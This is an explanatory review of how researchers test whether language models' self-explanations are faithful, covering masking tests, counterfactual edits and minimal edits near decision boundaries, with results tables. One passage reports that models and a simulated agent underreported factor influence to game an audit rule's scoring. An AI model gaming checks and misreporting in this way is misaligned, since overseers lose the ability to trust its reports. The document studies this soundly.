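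One task was to sort 200 titles of official food recalls by hazard, with six options such as "biological", "allergens" and "foreign bodies". The other was to judge 200 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. After each answer, the researchers asked the model in the same conversation for the phrases that had most influenced the answer, requesting as many as human annotators had marked in that text. They then masked the text twice, once starting with the words in those phrases and once leaving them until last, and chose at random among words of equal rank. For each order, they plotted the share of changed labels at each step. The two curves correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

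On the food recalls, all three models changed many labels as soon as their own phrases were masked, which is good evidence that the phrases mattered. But only Llama 3 kept its answers when the other words were masked first. The Gemma models changed theirs in that run too, so either they depended on words outside the phrases they had given, or the masks themselves disrupted their predictions.

The end of each curve depends on what the model answers when every word is masked. Gemma-2B labelled every fully masked recall "biological". It had already given that label to 30% of the recalls, so masking all the words in those did not change its answer. Gemma-7B labelled 92% of fully masked recalls "foreign bodies", a less common hazard, so its curve could go higher. Llama 3 responded in 83% of cases that the text was missing. A model's default answer can therefore raise or lower its score without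 any difference in its explanations. Randl and colleagues note that the models also had different masks, a built-in placeholder for unknown words in Gemma and a row of hash signs in Llama 3, which may explain some of the variation in their answers.

The results for film reviews were much less clear. With two labels, even masking the whole review changed the answer only half the time. Llama 3 mentioned the missing text in 19% of cases, perhaps because the prompt told it to reply only with "negative" or "positive". On the reviews, the models' phrases did about as well as the gradient and attention methods used for comparison. A reviewer's opinion tends to run through the whole snippet, while one or two words, such as "salmonella", are usually enough to decide a recall.

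The phrases that people had marked also did well in these tests. Randl and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' explanations pass because they imitate human judgment, without insight into the models' own workings. That may be right, but the curves can't distinguish imitation from a genuine report. If "salmonella" decides the matter for both the annotator and the model, either kind of explanation will name it.

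### Reading the probabilities directly

Testers do not need to ask an open model how confident it is, because they can read the probability it assigns to the word "positive" before it replies. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four Llama and Mistral models in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. The models judged film-review sentences and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model answered correctly, it then named the words that supported its answer, and the researchers masked those words and measured the probability again.

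The probability fell by similar amounts whether the researchers masked words the model had named, words people had marked, or words chosen by a method that traces the answer back through the network. So better measurement did not show that one way of choosing words was clearly best either. Two details of this study help explain why such tests are hard to interpret. With no limit on how many words they could name, the models named 80% of the words in a film-review sentence, where people had marked about 30%, so the researchers had to set a maximum. The tracing method also showed that the most influential words were usually in the instructions, such as the question itself. Masking only the review leaves those words in place, which limits how far the probability can fall.

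Real probabilities also make it possible to measure the highest score a one-word explanation can reach. Doi and colleagues found that this maximum was about 34% for the smaller Tulu-2 and 30% for the larger one. The ChatGPT study's 16% and 7% look less poor by comparison, although it used different texts and models.

A longer output has no single label whose probability the tester could read. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses forced decoding instead. The tester alters the input, feeds the model its original output one token at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. The total is then scaled between two reference points, the full input and no input. To score a set of sentences, the tester takes the scaled total for those sentences alone and subtracts the scaled total for the input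 without them. A positive difference means that the chosen sentences support the output better than the rest of the input does.

On a set of biographies, the paper compared whole outputs by their similarity in meaning. Models' self-explanations had negative gaps, meaning that the output stayed closer to the original when the tester removed the cited sentences than when the tester kept only those sentences. The gaps could be negative even if the explanations were accurate, because removing one cited sentence out of ten still leaves the model nine to work from. Models can also write plausible biographies from memory, which keeps the output similar whatever the tester removes.

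The amount of text left over also causes problems in other graded tests. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove part of each token's internal representation in proportion to its score, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the input, and may do better for that reason alone. The same would apply to a chatbot that tends to give words high scores.

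### Counting changed answers in the models of 2026

Recent tests of commercial models rely less on stated confidence. Instead, the tester alters one part of the input several times, or repeats the same altered question, and counts how often the answer changes. The altered parts have also grown from single words to whole facts, paragraphs or form fields.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, four of them GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning. In one task, the model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and picked one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four suspicious passages from 1 to 5. Each time, it also ranked the three factors that it said had influenced it most. To calculate a necessity score, the researchers altered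 one factor and reran the task three times to see whether the answer changed. For a sufficiency score, they kept one factor, hid the other client fields or suspicious passages, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

The models' rankings correlated with necessity at 0.35 for the advisors and 0.43 for the risky prompts, and with sufficiency at 0.35 and 0.58. These correlations are much higher than the zeros for ChatGPT in 2023. Newer models may partly explain the difference, but changing a client's age is also a much larger intervention than deleting one word from a review. The measurement is still coarse because three repeats allow only four possible scores.

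A decent ranking can still leave out something important. In 58% of the advisor cases, at least one field the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the weakest of the three it had named. The figure was 26% for the risky prompts, partly because each prompt had at most one passage left to name. Pawar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, rank all 18 fields for 40 clients, which is the closest they came to scoring every word. Average necessity fell from 0.36 for the third-ranked field to 0.21 for the fourth, as expected. But in 55% of the responses, some field ranked fourth or lower scored higher than the weakest of the top three.

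Studies now use the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency for different quantities, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing results. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, define comprehensiveness as the share of answers that change when they mask the passages a model cited. They define sufficiency as the share of answers that stay the same when only those passages remain, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in Zhou and Shah's version. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.66 for comprehensiveness and 0.31 for sufficiency on English sentence pairs, and 0.27 and 0.62 on English fact-checking.

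All of these measures ignore the actual numbers that a model reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, check the numbers themselves. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated each factor's influence from 0 to 1. The researchers replaced or removed each factor in three ways and measured the share of those changes that flipped the answer. The score is:

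1 − average of (reported influence − measured share of flips)², over all factors

In the hiring example, a model reports 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0 and 0.3 for five factors whose true values are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00/5 = 0.80. This score seems respectable even though the model was badly wrong about two of the five factors.

The average scores were 0.97 on arithmetic word problems, 0.78 on questions about several paragraphs, 0.71 on questions that probe for social bias and 0.46 on yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts. A model that answered 0.5 for every factor could never score below 0.75, because no error could exceed 0.5. The models therefore did worse on the last two tasks than if they had given this uninformative answer every time. The arithmetic score may overstate how well the models judge importance, because changing a number in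 a sum usually changes the answer, and a model could do well by rating every number close to 1.

Checking every factor took about 14,000 queries per model. Zhang and colleagues show that saving queries by checking only the factors a model rates highly rewards underreporting. A factor rated zero is not checked, whereas even an honest rating can lose points because three trials give a noisy estimate. In their simulations, an agent that maximised its score reported zero for 37% of the factors. Spreading a tenth of the checks evenly over all factors, regardless of the ratings, restored honest reporting to about 98%. The real models mostly chose to report zeros when the researchers showed them the expected score for each possible report, but they adapted much less when given only a description of the checking rule.

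## Asking for an edit that changes the answer, and checking that it does

In a counterfactual test, the model edits the text so that its answer should change to a particular new one, and the tester then asks the original question about the edited text. The edited text has no gaps or masks, so the tester doesn't have to work out whether the answer changed because of the missing words or because of the masks.

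### The procedure

For a film review, the test goes as follows.

1. Ask the model to classify the review, and record its answer.
2. Choose a target, which is a different answer that the edit should lead to.
3. Ask for the edit. Madsen and colleagues asked for one "such that the sentiment is 'positive'" and added "Make as few edits as possible."
4. Keep only the edited review. Llama 2 often began its reply by announcing a revised version "with a positive sentiment". If that remark stays in, the next question gives away the target.
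5. Open a new session and repeat the question from step 1, with the edited review in place of the original.
6. Compare the new answer with the target.

Madsen and colleagues reused the classification prompt from their redaction test, including the notice about [REDACTED] words and the "unknown" option. The counterfactual test doesn't require either, but using the same prompt throughout made the three kinds of explanation easier to compare.

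Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, followed nearly the same steps with seven newer models. They requested the edit in the same conversation as the original answer, so the answer being explained was in the model's context. They then asked the final question twice, once in a fresh session and once with the earlier conversation included.

### Any different answer, or the promised one

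As before, *x* is the original text, *x′* is the edited text and *f* gives the model's answer. The target is *y′*, which always differs from *f(x)*. An edit can succeed in a loose sense or a strict one:

any different answer: *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*

the promised answer: *f(x′)* = *y′*

Validity uses the strict sense:

validity = number of edits with *f(x′)* = *y′* ÷ number of edits the model produced

When a task has three or more possible answers, an edit can change the model's answer without producing the one the tester asked for. This can't happen when there are only two. Suppose a model calls a post about a company's shares "bearish", and the tester asks for an edit that would make the model call it "bullish". If the model then calls the edited post "neutral", its answer has changed, but the edit is not valid because "neutral" is not the answer the tester requested.

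The strict sense is the better test of an explanation, because the model offered the edit as a way to reach one particular answer. Scrambling the text might also change the answer without explaining it. The loose sense is still useful because it shows that the altered words affected the answer. A tester who records the new answer, and not just a pass or a fail, can report both.

The same validity score also means different things on different tasks. A model that picked its second answer at random would reach the target half the time with two labels, a third of the time with three, and almost never on a maths problem. A validity of 50% is therefore poor for film reviews but would be impressive for maths.

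### Choosing the target

Madsen and colleagues used the opposite of the correct label as the target. This works only if the model got the original right, so they had to discard the examples it got wrong. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues instead based the target on the model's own answer. For tasks with fixed labels, they picked one of the other labels at random. For maths, they added a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer. The target then differs from the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so the test can include those examples.

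Choosing the target answer at random is fair, but it can hide differences in difficulty. Making a bearish post neutral may only require deleting an opinion, whereas making it bullish requires adding the opposite opinion. An average over both obscures which edits failed, so validity is worth reporting separately for each pair of original answer and target.

The tester can also leave the target unnamed. In a variant of their prompt, Madsen and colleagues asked for an edit after which the sentiment "becomes the opposite of what it currently is". For a positive or negative review, this still implies one label. On a multiple-choice question, an edit can pass by producing any of several other answers unless the prompt names the one it must produce. As they had expected, Madsen and colleagues found that naming the target made little difference to Llama 2's pass rate except on the two multiple-choice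 tasks.

In practice, the person affected by a decision often chooses the target answer. Someone a model has rejected for a loan wants to know what would get it approved, and has little use for an edit that changes the answer to "refer to a manager".

### A pass that rewrites the whole review

A valid edit can reveal very little, as Madsen and colleagues' Ned Kelly review shows. The rewrite that Llama 2 labelled positive kept almost nothing of the original. Even the complaint about the American setting became praise, since the setting now "only adds to the wild west atmosphere", and the hero's Irish accent became a minor matter, one of several "artistic liberties".

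An edit that changes this much at once can't show whether the original label depended on "awful", the complaint about the accent, or the general tone, because the new answer would be the same in each case. A model could even return the same glowing review of another film every time a tester asked for a positive version, and each edit would be valid without explaining the original label.

The variant with an unnamed target gave a more useful result. Llama 2 kept the structure of the review and swapped individual words, so that "awful" became "fantastic" and "worst" became "best". It also swapped nationalities, so the complaints were now that an American story seemed to take place in Australia and that an Irish Ned had an Australian accent. Llama 2 labelled this version positive as well.

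This pass shows that the complaints about mismatched setting and accent, which remained in the edited review, were not enough to keep the label negative once the review also called the film "fantastic" and "the best". In the earlier test, with "awful" and "worst" masked, the remaining complaints were enough. Together, the two tests suggest that the complaints decide the label only when there are no strong words of praise or blame to outweigh them.

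Some of the swaps probably had no effect. Llama 2 also changed "important" to "unimportant", which does little to make a review more favourable. Restoring such words one at a time would show whether the edit needed them, which tests its minimality rather than its validity.

Llama 2 rewrote the review when given any of the three published versions of the prompt that named the target, and swapped words when given two versions that did not. Asking for a "positive" review may lead the model to write one from scratch, while asking for the "opposite" may lead it to reverse each phrase. But the evidence is limited to one review, with one reply to each prompt.

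### Seven models and six datasets

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the test on a much wider range of material, using six datasets. Two concern people. DiscrimEval has 70 invented decisions, such as whether to grant somebody a loan or medical treatment, and the researchers always made the person a 20-year-old white woman. FolkTexts describes people from US census data, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The other four contain posts about financial news, one-sentence film reviews (SST2), sentence pairs in which the first may imply or contradict the second, and school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers used all of DiscrimEval, sampled 250 maths problems from GSM8K, and sampled 250 texts for each label from the other datasets.

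They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Mistral. The seventh model was a 32-billion-parameter one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. In the main runs, they turned randomness off.

They report three measures. The generation rate is the share of requests that produced a usable edit. A single full stop does not count as usable, nor does a text much shorter than the original. Validity is the share of usable edits that led to the target answer in a fresh session. Edit distance, calculated only for valid edits, is the amount of text changed as a percentage of the longer version's length.

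The table gives validity for each model, with the generation rate in parentheses. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Decisions | Income | Finance posts | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 37 (16) | 0 (0.2) | 86 (99) | 98 (93) | 91 (99) | 2 (19) |
| Gemma 27B | 84 (100) | 100 (100) | 75 (100) | 99 (100) | 23 (100) | 6 (97) |
| Llama 8B | 33 (89) | 6 (99) | 65 (81) | 42 (72) | 61 (80) | 4 (67) |
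| Llama 70B | 90 (100) | 67 (100) | 88 (99) | 94 (98) | 87 (100) | 13 (96) |
| Mistral 7B | 86 (100) | 68 (100) | 82 (99) | 84 (85) | 58 (100) | 6 (91) |
| Mistral 24B | 84 (100) | 53 (100) | 82 (100) | 98 (100) | 84 (100) | 0 (92) |
| R1 32B | 84 (100) | 34 (100) | 77 (99) | 92 (99) | 72 (100) | 3 (93) |

Most models nearly always produced an edit, but Gemma 9B did so for only 16% of the DiscrimEval decisions. Its 37% validity there amounts to about four successes in 70 requests. On the income task, it produced only one edit in 500 requests, a generation rate of 0.2%. Multiplying the generation rate by the validity gives the share of all requests that succeeded. For example, Llama 8B produced a usable edit for 72% of film reviews, and 42% of those edits were valid, so about 30% of all requests succeeded.

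The results depend heavily on the task. Llama 70B reached 94% on film reviews and 13% on maths, which was the best maths result of any model. The models differed most on the income task, where Gemma 27B reached 100% and Llama 8B reached 6%. A very low figure on a two-label task means that the model nearly always repeated its original answer. This could happen if it made the same prediction for almost everybody, whatever their description included. The edits would then fail because the model would rarely give the other answer to any description, which a tester would want to know.

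Gemma 27B's validity on sentence pairs was 23%, below the one in three expected from guessing. The smaller Gemma reached 91% on the same task. Nothing in the set-up obviously explains the difference, which is a reason not to assume that a model's success on one task will carry over to another.

The valid edits varied just as much in size. On the income task, Mistral 24B's changed 5% of the text and Llama 70B's changed 9%. On film reviews, they changed 48% and 42%, and Gemma 27B's changed 72%. Part of the difference between tasks comes from length, because changing a few words alters a larger share of a short review than of a long income description. Mistral 24B's edit distance on maths appears as 0 because it had no valid edits to measure.

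### The claim that smaller models do better

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, the larger models tended to produce valid edits at a higher rate than the smaller ones, although they wrote the opposite in the February 2025 version of their paper. Llama 70B beat Llama 8B on all six datasets, often by a wide margin (90% against 33% on the decisions, and 94% against 42% on film reviews). Across the three families, the larger model did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons and the smaller one in five, with one tie.

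They also described the sentence pairs as an exception where the larger Gemma did better, but in the table it did much worse. Both statements become correct if "smaller" and "larger" are swapped, so they most likely mixed up the two words. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues published the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, with an abstract that listed model size among the factors they had varied but drew no conclusion about its effect.

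Even the corrected claim needs caution. The Mistral results are mixed, with three wins for the smaller model, two for the larger and a tie. Three of Gemma 27B's four wins came on tasks where Gemma 9B produced few edits or almost none. The models in the other two pairs also differ in age as well as size, since Llama 70B is version 3.3 and Llama 8B is version 3.1, and the two Mistral models come from different generations. Three pairs are too few to separate these effects. Kalyvas and colleagues have since tested ten open models.

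### Leaving the earlier conversation in view

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the final question a second way, leaving the original answer and the request for the edit in view when they asked the model about its edited text. The difference in validity between this and a fresh session therefore reflects whether the model could see the earlier conversation. The table gives validity in a fresh session, then with the earlier conversation in view.

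| Model | Film reviews | Finance posts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 98 → 100 | 86 → 97 | 2 → 21 |
| Gemma 27B | 99 → 99 | 75 → 92 | 6 → 85 |
| Llama 8B | 42 → 32 | 65 → 35 | 4 → 17 |
| Llama 70B | 94 → 86 | 88 → 71 | 13 → 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 84 → 82 | 82 → 94 | 6 → 52 |
| Mistral 24B | 98 → 99 | 82 → 100 | 0 → 86 |
| R1 32B | 92 → 54 | 77 → 96 | 3 → 54 |

On maths, every model improved, and Mistral 24B went from 0% to 86%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take this as a sign that information that should be irrelevant affects the models' mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models copied the target. If the conversation contains a request for a problem whose answer is 25, a model can answer "25" without doing any arithmetic. Madsen and colleagues insisted on a new session because of this risk.

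But validity fell in 13 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, which copying the target can't explain. It rose in 25 and stayed the same in four. On film reviews, the R1 model's validity dropped from 92% to 54%. Both Llama models did worse on four of the six datasets when the earlier conversation was visible. Perhaps they were repeating their first answer, which was also visible, though the study did not test this.

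Checking an edit in the same session can raise or lower measured validity, so a tester can't treat the result as an upper limit. It also changes how models compare. On the finance posts, Llama 70B had the highest validity of all seven models in fresh sessions and the second lowest with the conversation in view. A same-session check mixes the effect of the edit with the model's response to its own earlier messages, and a tester can't separate the two from the result alone.

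Ordinary users would naturally check an edit in the same session. For example, an applicant who has just received a suggested change to a résumé would probably ask "So would you say yes now?" in the same chat. The reply is poor evidence of how the model would judge the new résumé in a separate chat.

### What failure on mathematics means

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved a problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies then triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total:

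(2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16

The researchers asked for a revised problem with the answer 25. The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives:

(3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22

In a fresh session, the model answered its own revised problem with 26. The target was 25, and the correct answer was 22.

Writing a valid edit here is harder than solving the original problem, because the model has to work backwards from the answer. Half of 25 is 12.5, subtracting 2 leaves 10.5, and a third of that is 3.5 pounds, which is what the box should have started with. No whole number would have worked, because the last step doubles the weight and 25 is odd. By contrast, the model can change the sentiment of a review without calculating anything, by replacing "awful" with "fantastic".

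The model then also has to solve the new problem, and the researchers asked for the answer without any working. Suppose a model writes a correct problem 40% of the time and solves such problems 40% of the time (both numbers are invented). Leaving aside lucky errors, its validity would be 16%, a little above the best maths result in the study. A model with moderate skill at both steps would therefore score poorly on the test.

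Since the test compares the model's answer with the target and ignores the correct answer, four outcomes are possible:

| Revised problem really gives the target? | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The target | Valid |
| Yes | Something else | Not valid |
| No | The target | Valid |
| No | Something else | Not valid |

The third row is scored correctly, although it looks like a mistake. If the model had answered 25 to the problem with 3 pounds, it would have got the arithmetic wrong but still correctly predicted its own answer. The second row is rightly scored as a failure for the same reason, because a good mathematician would have answered 25 to the edited problem but this model did not.

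The low maths figures show that these models are bad at predicting their own answers to new problems, but they are weaker evidence that the models misreport what their original answers depended on. In the example, the edit changed the starting weight, which does determine the answer, and the model's answer changed from 16 to 26, which counts as a pass by the loose standard. That standard is too easy for maths, because changing almost any number in a problem changes the solution. Neither version of the test shows much about whether the model understood its first answer.

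A tester can work out the correct answer to each revised problem to see whether the model went wrong in writing the problem or in solving it. Letting the model show its working in both steps would reduce the effect of arithmetic errors, but it would test a different way of answering.

The edit can also come from outside the model being tested. Anthropic's CHIVE, an automated pipeline from 2026, looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts of a model's work and investigates each case by editing the prompt. In one example, a Gemma model makes a coding error, and the proposed explanation is that the parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An explanation can pass this test even if the model that made the error is bad at writing edits. But the test measures whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, not whether the model can find a change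 that would alter its own answer.

### Asking for the reasons first

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried a two-part request, intended to keep the edits small. The model first identified the parts of the text that had led to its answer, which they call rationales, and then changed only those parts to reach the target. This is sensible, since a model allowed to change only "awful" and "worst" could not have produced the Ned Kelly rewrite.

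The effect on validity was mixed. Validity rose from 0% to more than 70% for one pairing of model and dataset, but fell from 90% to 47% for another.

The rise may not be real. With randomness off, the researchers report a validity for this pairing of 74% in a fresh session and 1% with the earlier conversation in view. With moderate randomness, the figures are almost reversed, at 1% and 67%. It seems more likely that two columns were swapped in one of the tables than that moderate randomness had this effect. If the error is in the table with randomness off, asking for reasons raised validity in a fresh session from 0% to 1%.

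The fall is easier to understand, because a model that may change only the words it named will fail if it named the wrong ones, whereas a model that may change anything can rewrite the text until the target is obvious. The lower figure may therefore come from a better test. Unlike a complete rewrite, a successful edit confined to the named words supports the model's account of which words mattered.

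Such large changes between prompts also make a failed check hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to produce a valid edit for that text, or it might have produced one if the tester had reworded the request or asked again. They therefore regard failures as less informative than passes, which is reasonable if the question is what a model is capable of. But they also consider it a serious problem if even one prompt yields unfaithful explanations, because most users will ask once, in their own words, and will not check the result.

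## Measuring whether the edit is larger than it needs to be

Like the Ned Kelly rewrite, an edit to a set of figures can be valid and still reveal little. Suppose a model has judged that a house costs less than $1.5 million, and a tester asks it for an edit that would change its answer to "more". If the model describes a mansion, the edit will almost certainly be valid, but the tester won't know how much of the change was needed.

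A minimal edit is more informative than a larger one. If the model answers "less" at 4,000 square feet and "more" at 4,500, an edit to 4,500 shows where its answer changes. Researchers call the line between inputs that get different answers the model's decision boundary.

### Why the smallest change

The preference for small changes comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis argued that the statement "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds where they have no tails but everything else is as similar to our world as it can be. Worlds where tailless kangaroos get about on crutches don't count, because they are too different from ours.

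Wachter and colleagues applied this idea to automated decisions, so their ideal explanation describes the smallest change. An income of £10 million would have been enough for their loan applicant, but telling the applicant that wouldn't help.

They did not think the smallest change was always the best one to report. The smallest change might be to an applicant's age, for instance, which the applicant can't alter, and several different nearby changes may be more useful than the nearest one. They also noted that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. Any claim that an edit is minimal therefore depends on the chosen measure.

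*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) warns that searching only for the closest change can find edits that exploit a quirk of the model and mean nothing to a person. Such an edit would be bad advice for a loan applicant, but this is less of a problem for a tester, since the quirk is part of how the model decides.

### Closeness in free text

For ordinary text, researchers usually measure how much of the original an edit preserves. Kalyvas and colleagues report closeness, which is 1 minus the edit distance that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, written as a fraction. The distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Suppose a model changes "The plot is dull and the acting is awful" to "The plot is gripping and the acting is superb". It has replaced two of the nine words, so closeness measured in words is 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78.

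This edit is small, but changing "awful" alone might have been enough, which would make the edit twice as large as necessary. Restoring some of the original words would test this, but an edit with five changes has 30 partial versions to try. If any of them works, the edit wasn't minimal. If none does, the edit needed all of its changes, but a completely different edit might still have worked with fewer.

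Ruling that out takes far more work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 90,000 ways to replace one word in the nine-word sentence and about 3.6 billion ways to replace two. So Kalyvas and colleagues say their closeness scores don't show that any edit was the smallest possible.

### Asking about every possible input

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem by building three datasets, each containing every combination of a few features. This kept the set of possible inputs small enough that they could ask a model about all of them.

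| Task | Features | Question | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | Above $50,000 a year? | 1,920 |
| House prices | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | Above $1.5 million? | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | Heart disease or not? | 1,936 |

The model first answered the question for every possible input, each in a separate conversation. After each answer, the researchers asked it in the same conversation to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. They then looked up the revised input in the table of first answers, so they didn't need to ask the model again. The table also showed the nearest input that got the other answer, which can't be found for free text.

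The researchers asked for each edit with two prompts. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked for revised data that would get the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate distance. Both prompts listed the allowed values for every feature.

### The three measures

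Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and then averages over the features. For *p* features:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*p*) × sum of [ |change in feature| ÷ range of feature ]

For a category such as sex, the change counts as 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it differs. Education counts by its position in the list of 24 levels. Distance runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite corners of the dataset. (The general formula in the paper's appendix is for similarity, and gives 1 for identical inputs, so anyone rebuilding the test should use the version above.)

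The other two measures compare the model's edit with the nearest input that would have changed its answer:

excess distance = *d*(original, model's edit) − *d*(original, nearest input with the other answer)

exact match = share of all inputs for which the model's edit is a nearest input with the other answer

Mayne and colleagues average excess distance over valid edits only. Validity and exact match cover every input in the dataset.

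### An example from the income data

Ages in the income data span 79 years, and education spans 23 steps. The distance is averaged over these two features, so one year of age adds 1/79 ÷ 2 = 0.006 and one step of education adds 1/23 ÷ 2 = 0.022. One step of education thus counts as much as about three and a half years of age.

Suppose a model puts a 30-year-old with a high school diploma below $50,000. The flip points in this table are invented:

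| Education | Levels up | Nearest age with "above" | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 0 | 50 | 0.127 |
| GED (equivalent certificate) | 1 | 50 | 0.148 |
| Some college, under a year | 2 | 45 | 0.138 |
| Some college, a year or more | 3 | 42 | 0.141 |
| Associate's degree | 4 | 33 | 0.106 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5 | 30 | 0.109 |

Higher degrees are further away, and suppose that nobody without a diploma gets "above". The nearest flipping input is then a 33-year-old with an associate's degree, at 0.106. Four possible edits would score as follows:

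| Model's edit | Distance | New answer | Excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, master's degree | 0.225 | Above | 0.119 | No |
| 30, bachelor's degree | 0.109 | Above | 0.003 | No |
| 33, associate's degree | 0.106 | Above | 0 | Yes |
| 32, associate's degree | 0.100 | Below | Not counted | No |

Over these four edits, validity is 75%, exact match is 25% and mean excess distance is 0.041.

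The second edit just misses an exact match, though many people would find it the best explanation of the four because it changes only one thing. Exact match is strict, and it depends on the arbitrary rule that every step between education levels counts the same. Moving from a diploma to its equivalent, the GED, counts as much as moving from an associate's degree to a bachelor's.

Mayne and colleagues describe excess distance as how far an edit overshoots the boundary, but that description isn't always accurate. In this example, the edit that produces a 50-year-old with a high school diploma lands exactly on the boundary, yet its excess distance is 0.021 because a smaller edit would also reach the boundary.

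The fourth edit missed by one year and has no effect on mean excess distance. A model that fails on all the difficult inputs can therefore have a very good average on the rest. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how far invalid edits fell short.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two open models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Each cell gives the result for the unconstrained prompt, then for the minimal prompt. Validity is a percentage, and "excess" is mean excess distance.

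| Model | Income: validity | Income: excess | Houses: validity | Houses: excess | Heart: validity | Heart: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 100 → 15 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 100 → 32 | 0.19 → 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 100 → 10 | 0.41 → 0.01 | 100 → 25 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| R1 32B | 89 → 11 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 92 → 13 | 0.35 → 0.01 | 94 → 34 | 0.41 → 0.02 |
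| R1 70B | 93 → 10 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 78 → 21 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 91 → 25 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 0.11 → 0.02 | 100 → 18 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 100 → 23 | 0.47 → 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 100 → 19 | 0.38 → 0.05 | 100 → 19 | 0.34 → 0.01 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 0.16 → 0.02 | 100 → 40 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 100 → 32 | 0.50 → 0.02 |

On the income data, average validity fell from 97% with the unconstrained prompt to 36% with the minimal one. On the other two datasets it fell from 96% to 20% and from 98% to 27%.

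With the unconstrained prompt, o3's edits were always valid but much larger than necessary. Its excess distances across the three datasets were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. The last figure is for heart disease, and it means the average edit overshot by half the span of the dataset. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

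Exact matches were rare, averaging 2.9% with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% with the minimal-edit prompt. No model got above 32% on any dataset. For the two R1 models, asking for a minimal edit to the income data reduced exact matches, from 20% to 4% for the larger model and from 7% to 4% for the smaller.

The excess distances with the minimal prompt are low mostly because of which edits are included in the average, not because the models edited precisely. The models tended to make a tiny change whatever the input. A tiny change flips the answer only when the original is next to the decision boundary, so any that succeeds is close to minimal. When the original is further away, the answer stays the same and the edit is excluded from the average as invalid.

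Neither general ability nor written-out reasoning clearly helped. The pattern also survived changes to the set-up. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 rewordings of each prompt with Llama 3.3 70B on the house data, and none produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Adding randomness to the models' replies made little difference. With three other distance measures, Llama's validity still fell from 100% to 12% or 13%. (The paper labels that comparison as house prices, but its row for Gower's distance matches the income results, so it was probably run on the income data.)

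### What uncertainty alone would produce

A model that can't locate its decision boundary exactly has to trade validity against edit size. Adding a safety margin to its estimate makes the edit valid but too large, while using the estimate alone makes some edits fall short. If the estimates were too short as often as too long, about half of the model's minimal edits would be valid.

On the income data, Gemma, GPT-4.1 and o3 were at about half, and Claude was above it. Guesses with errors in both directions could produce these results. On house prices, six of the seven models were at 21% or below, so they fell short far more often than they overshot. Besides being unsure of the boundary, these six consistently underestimated how much had to change.

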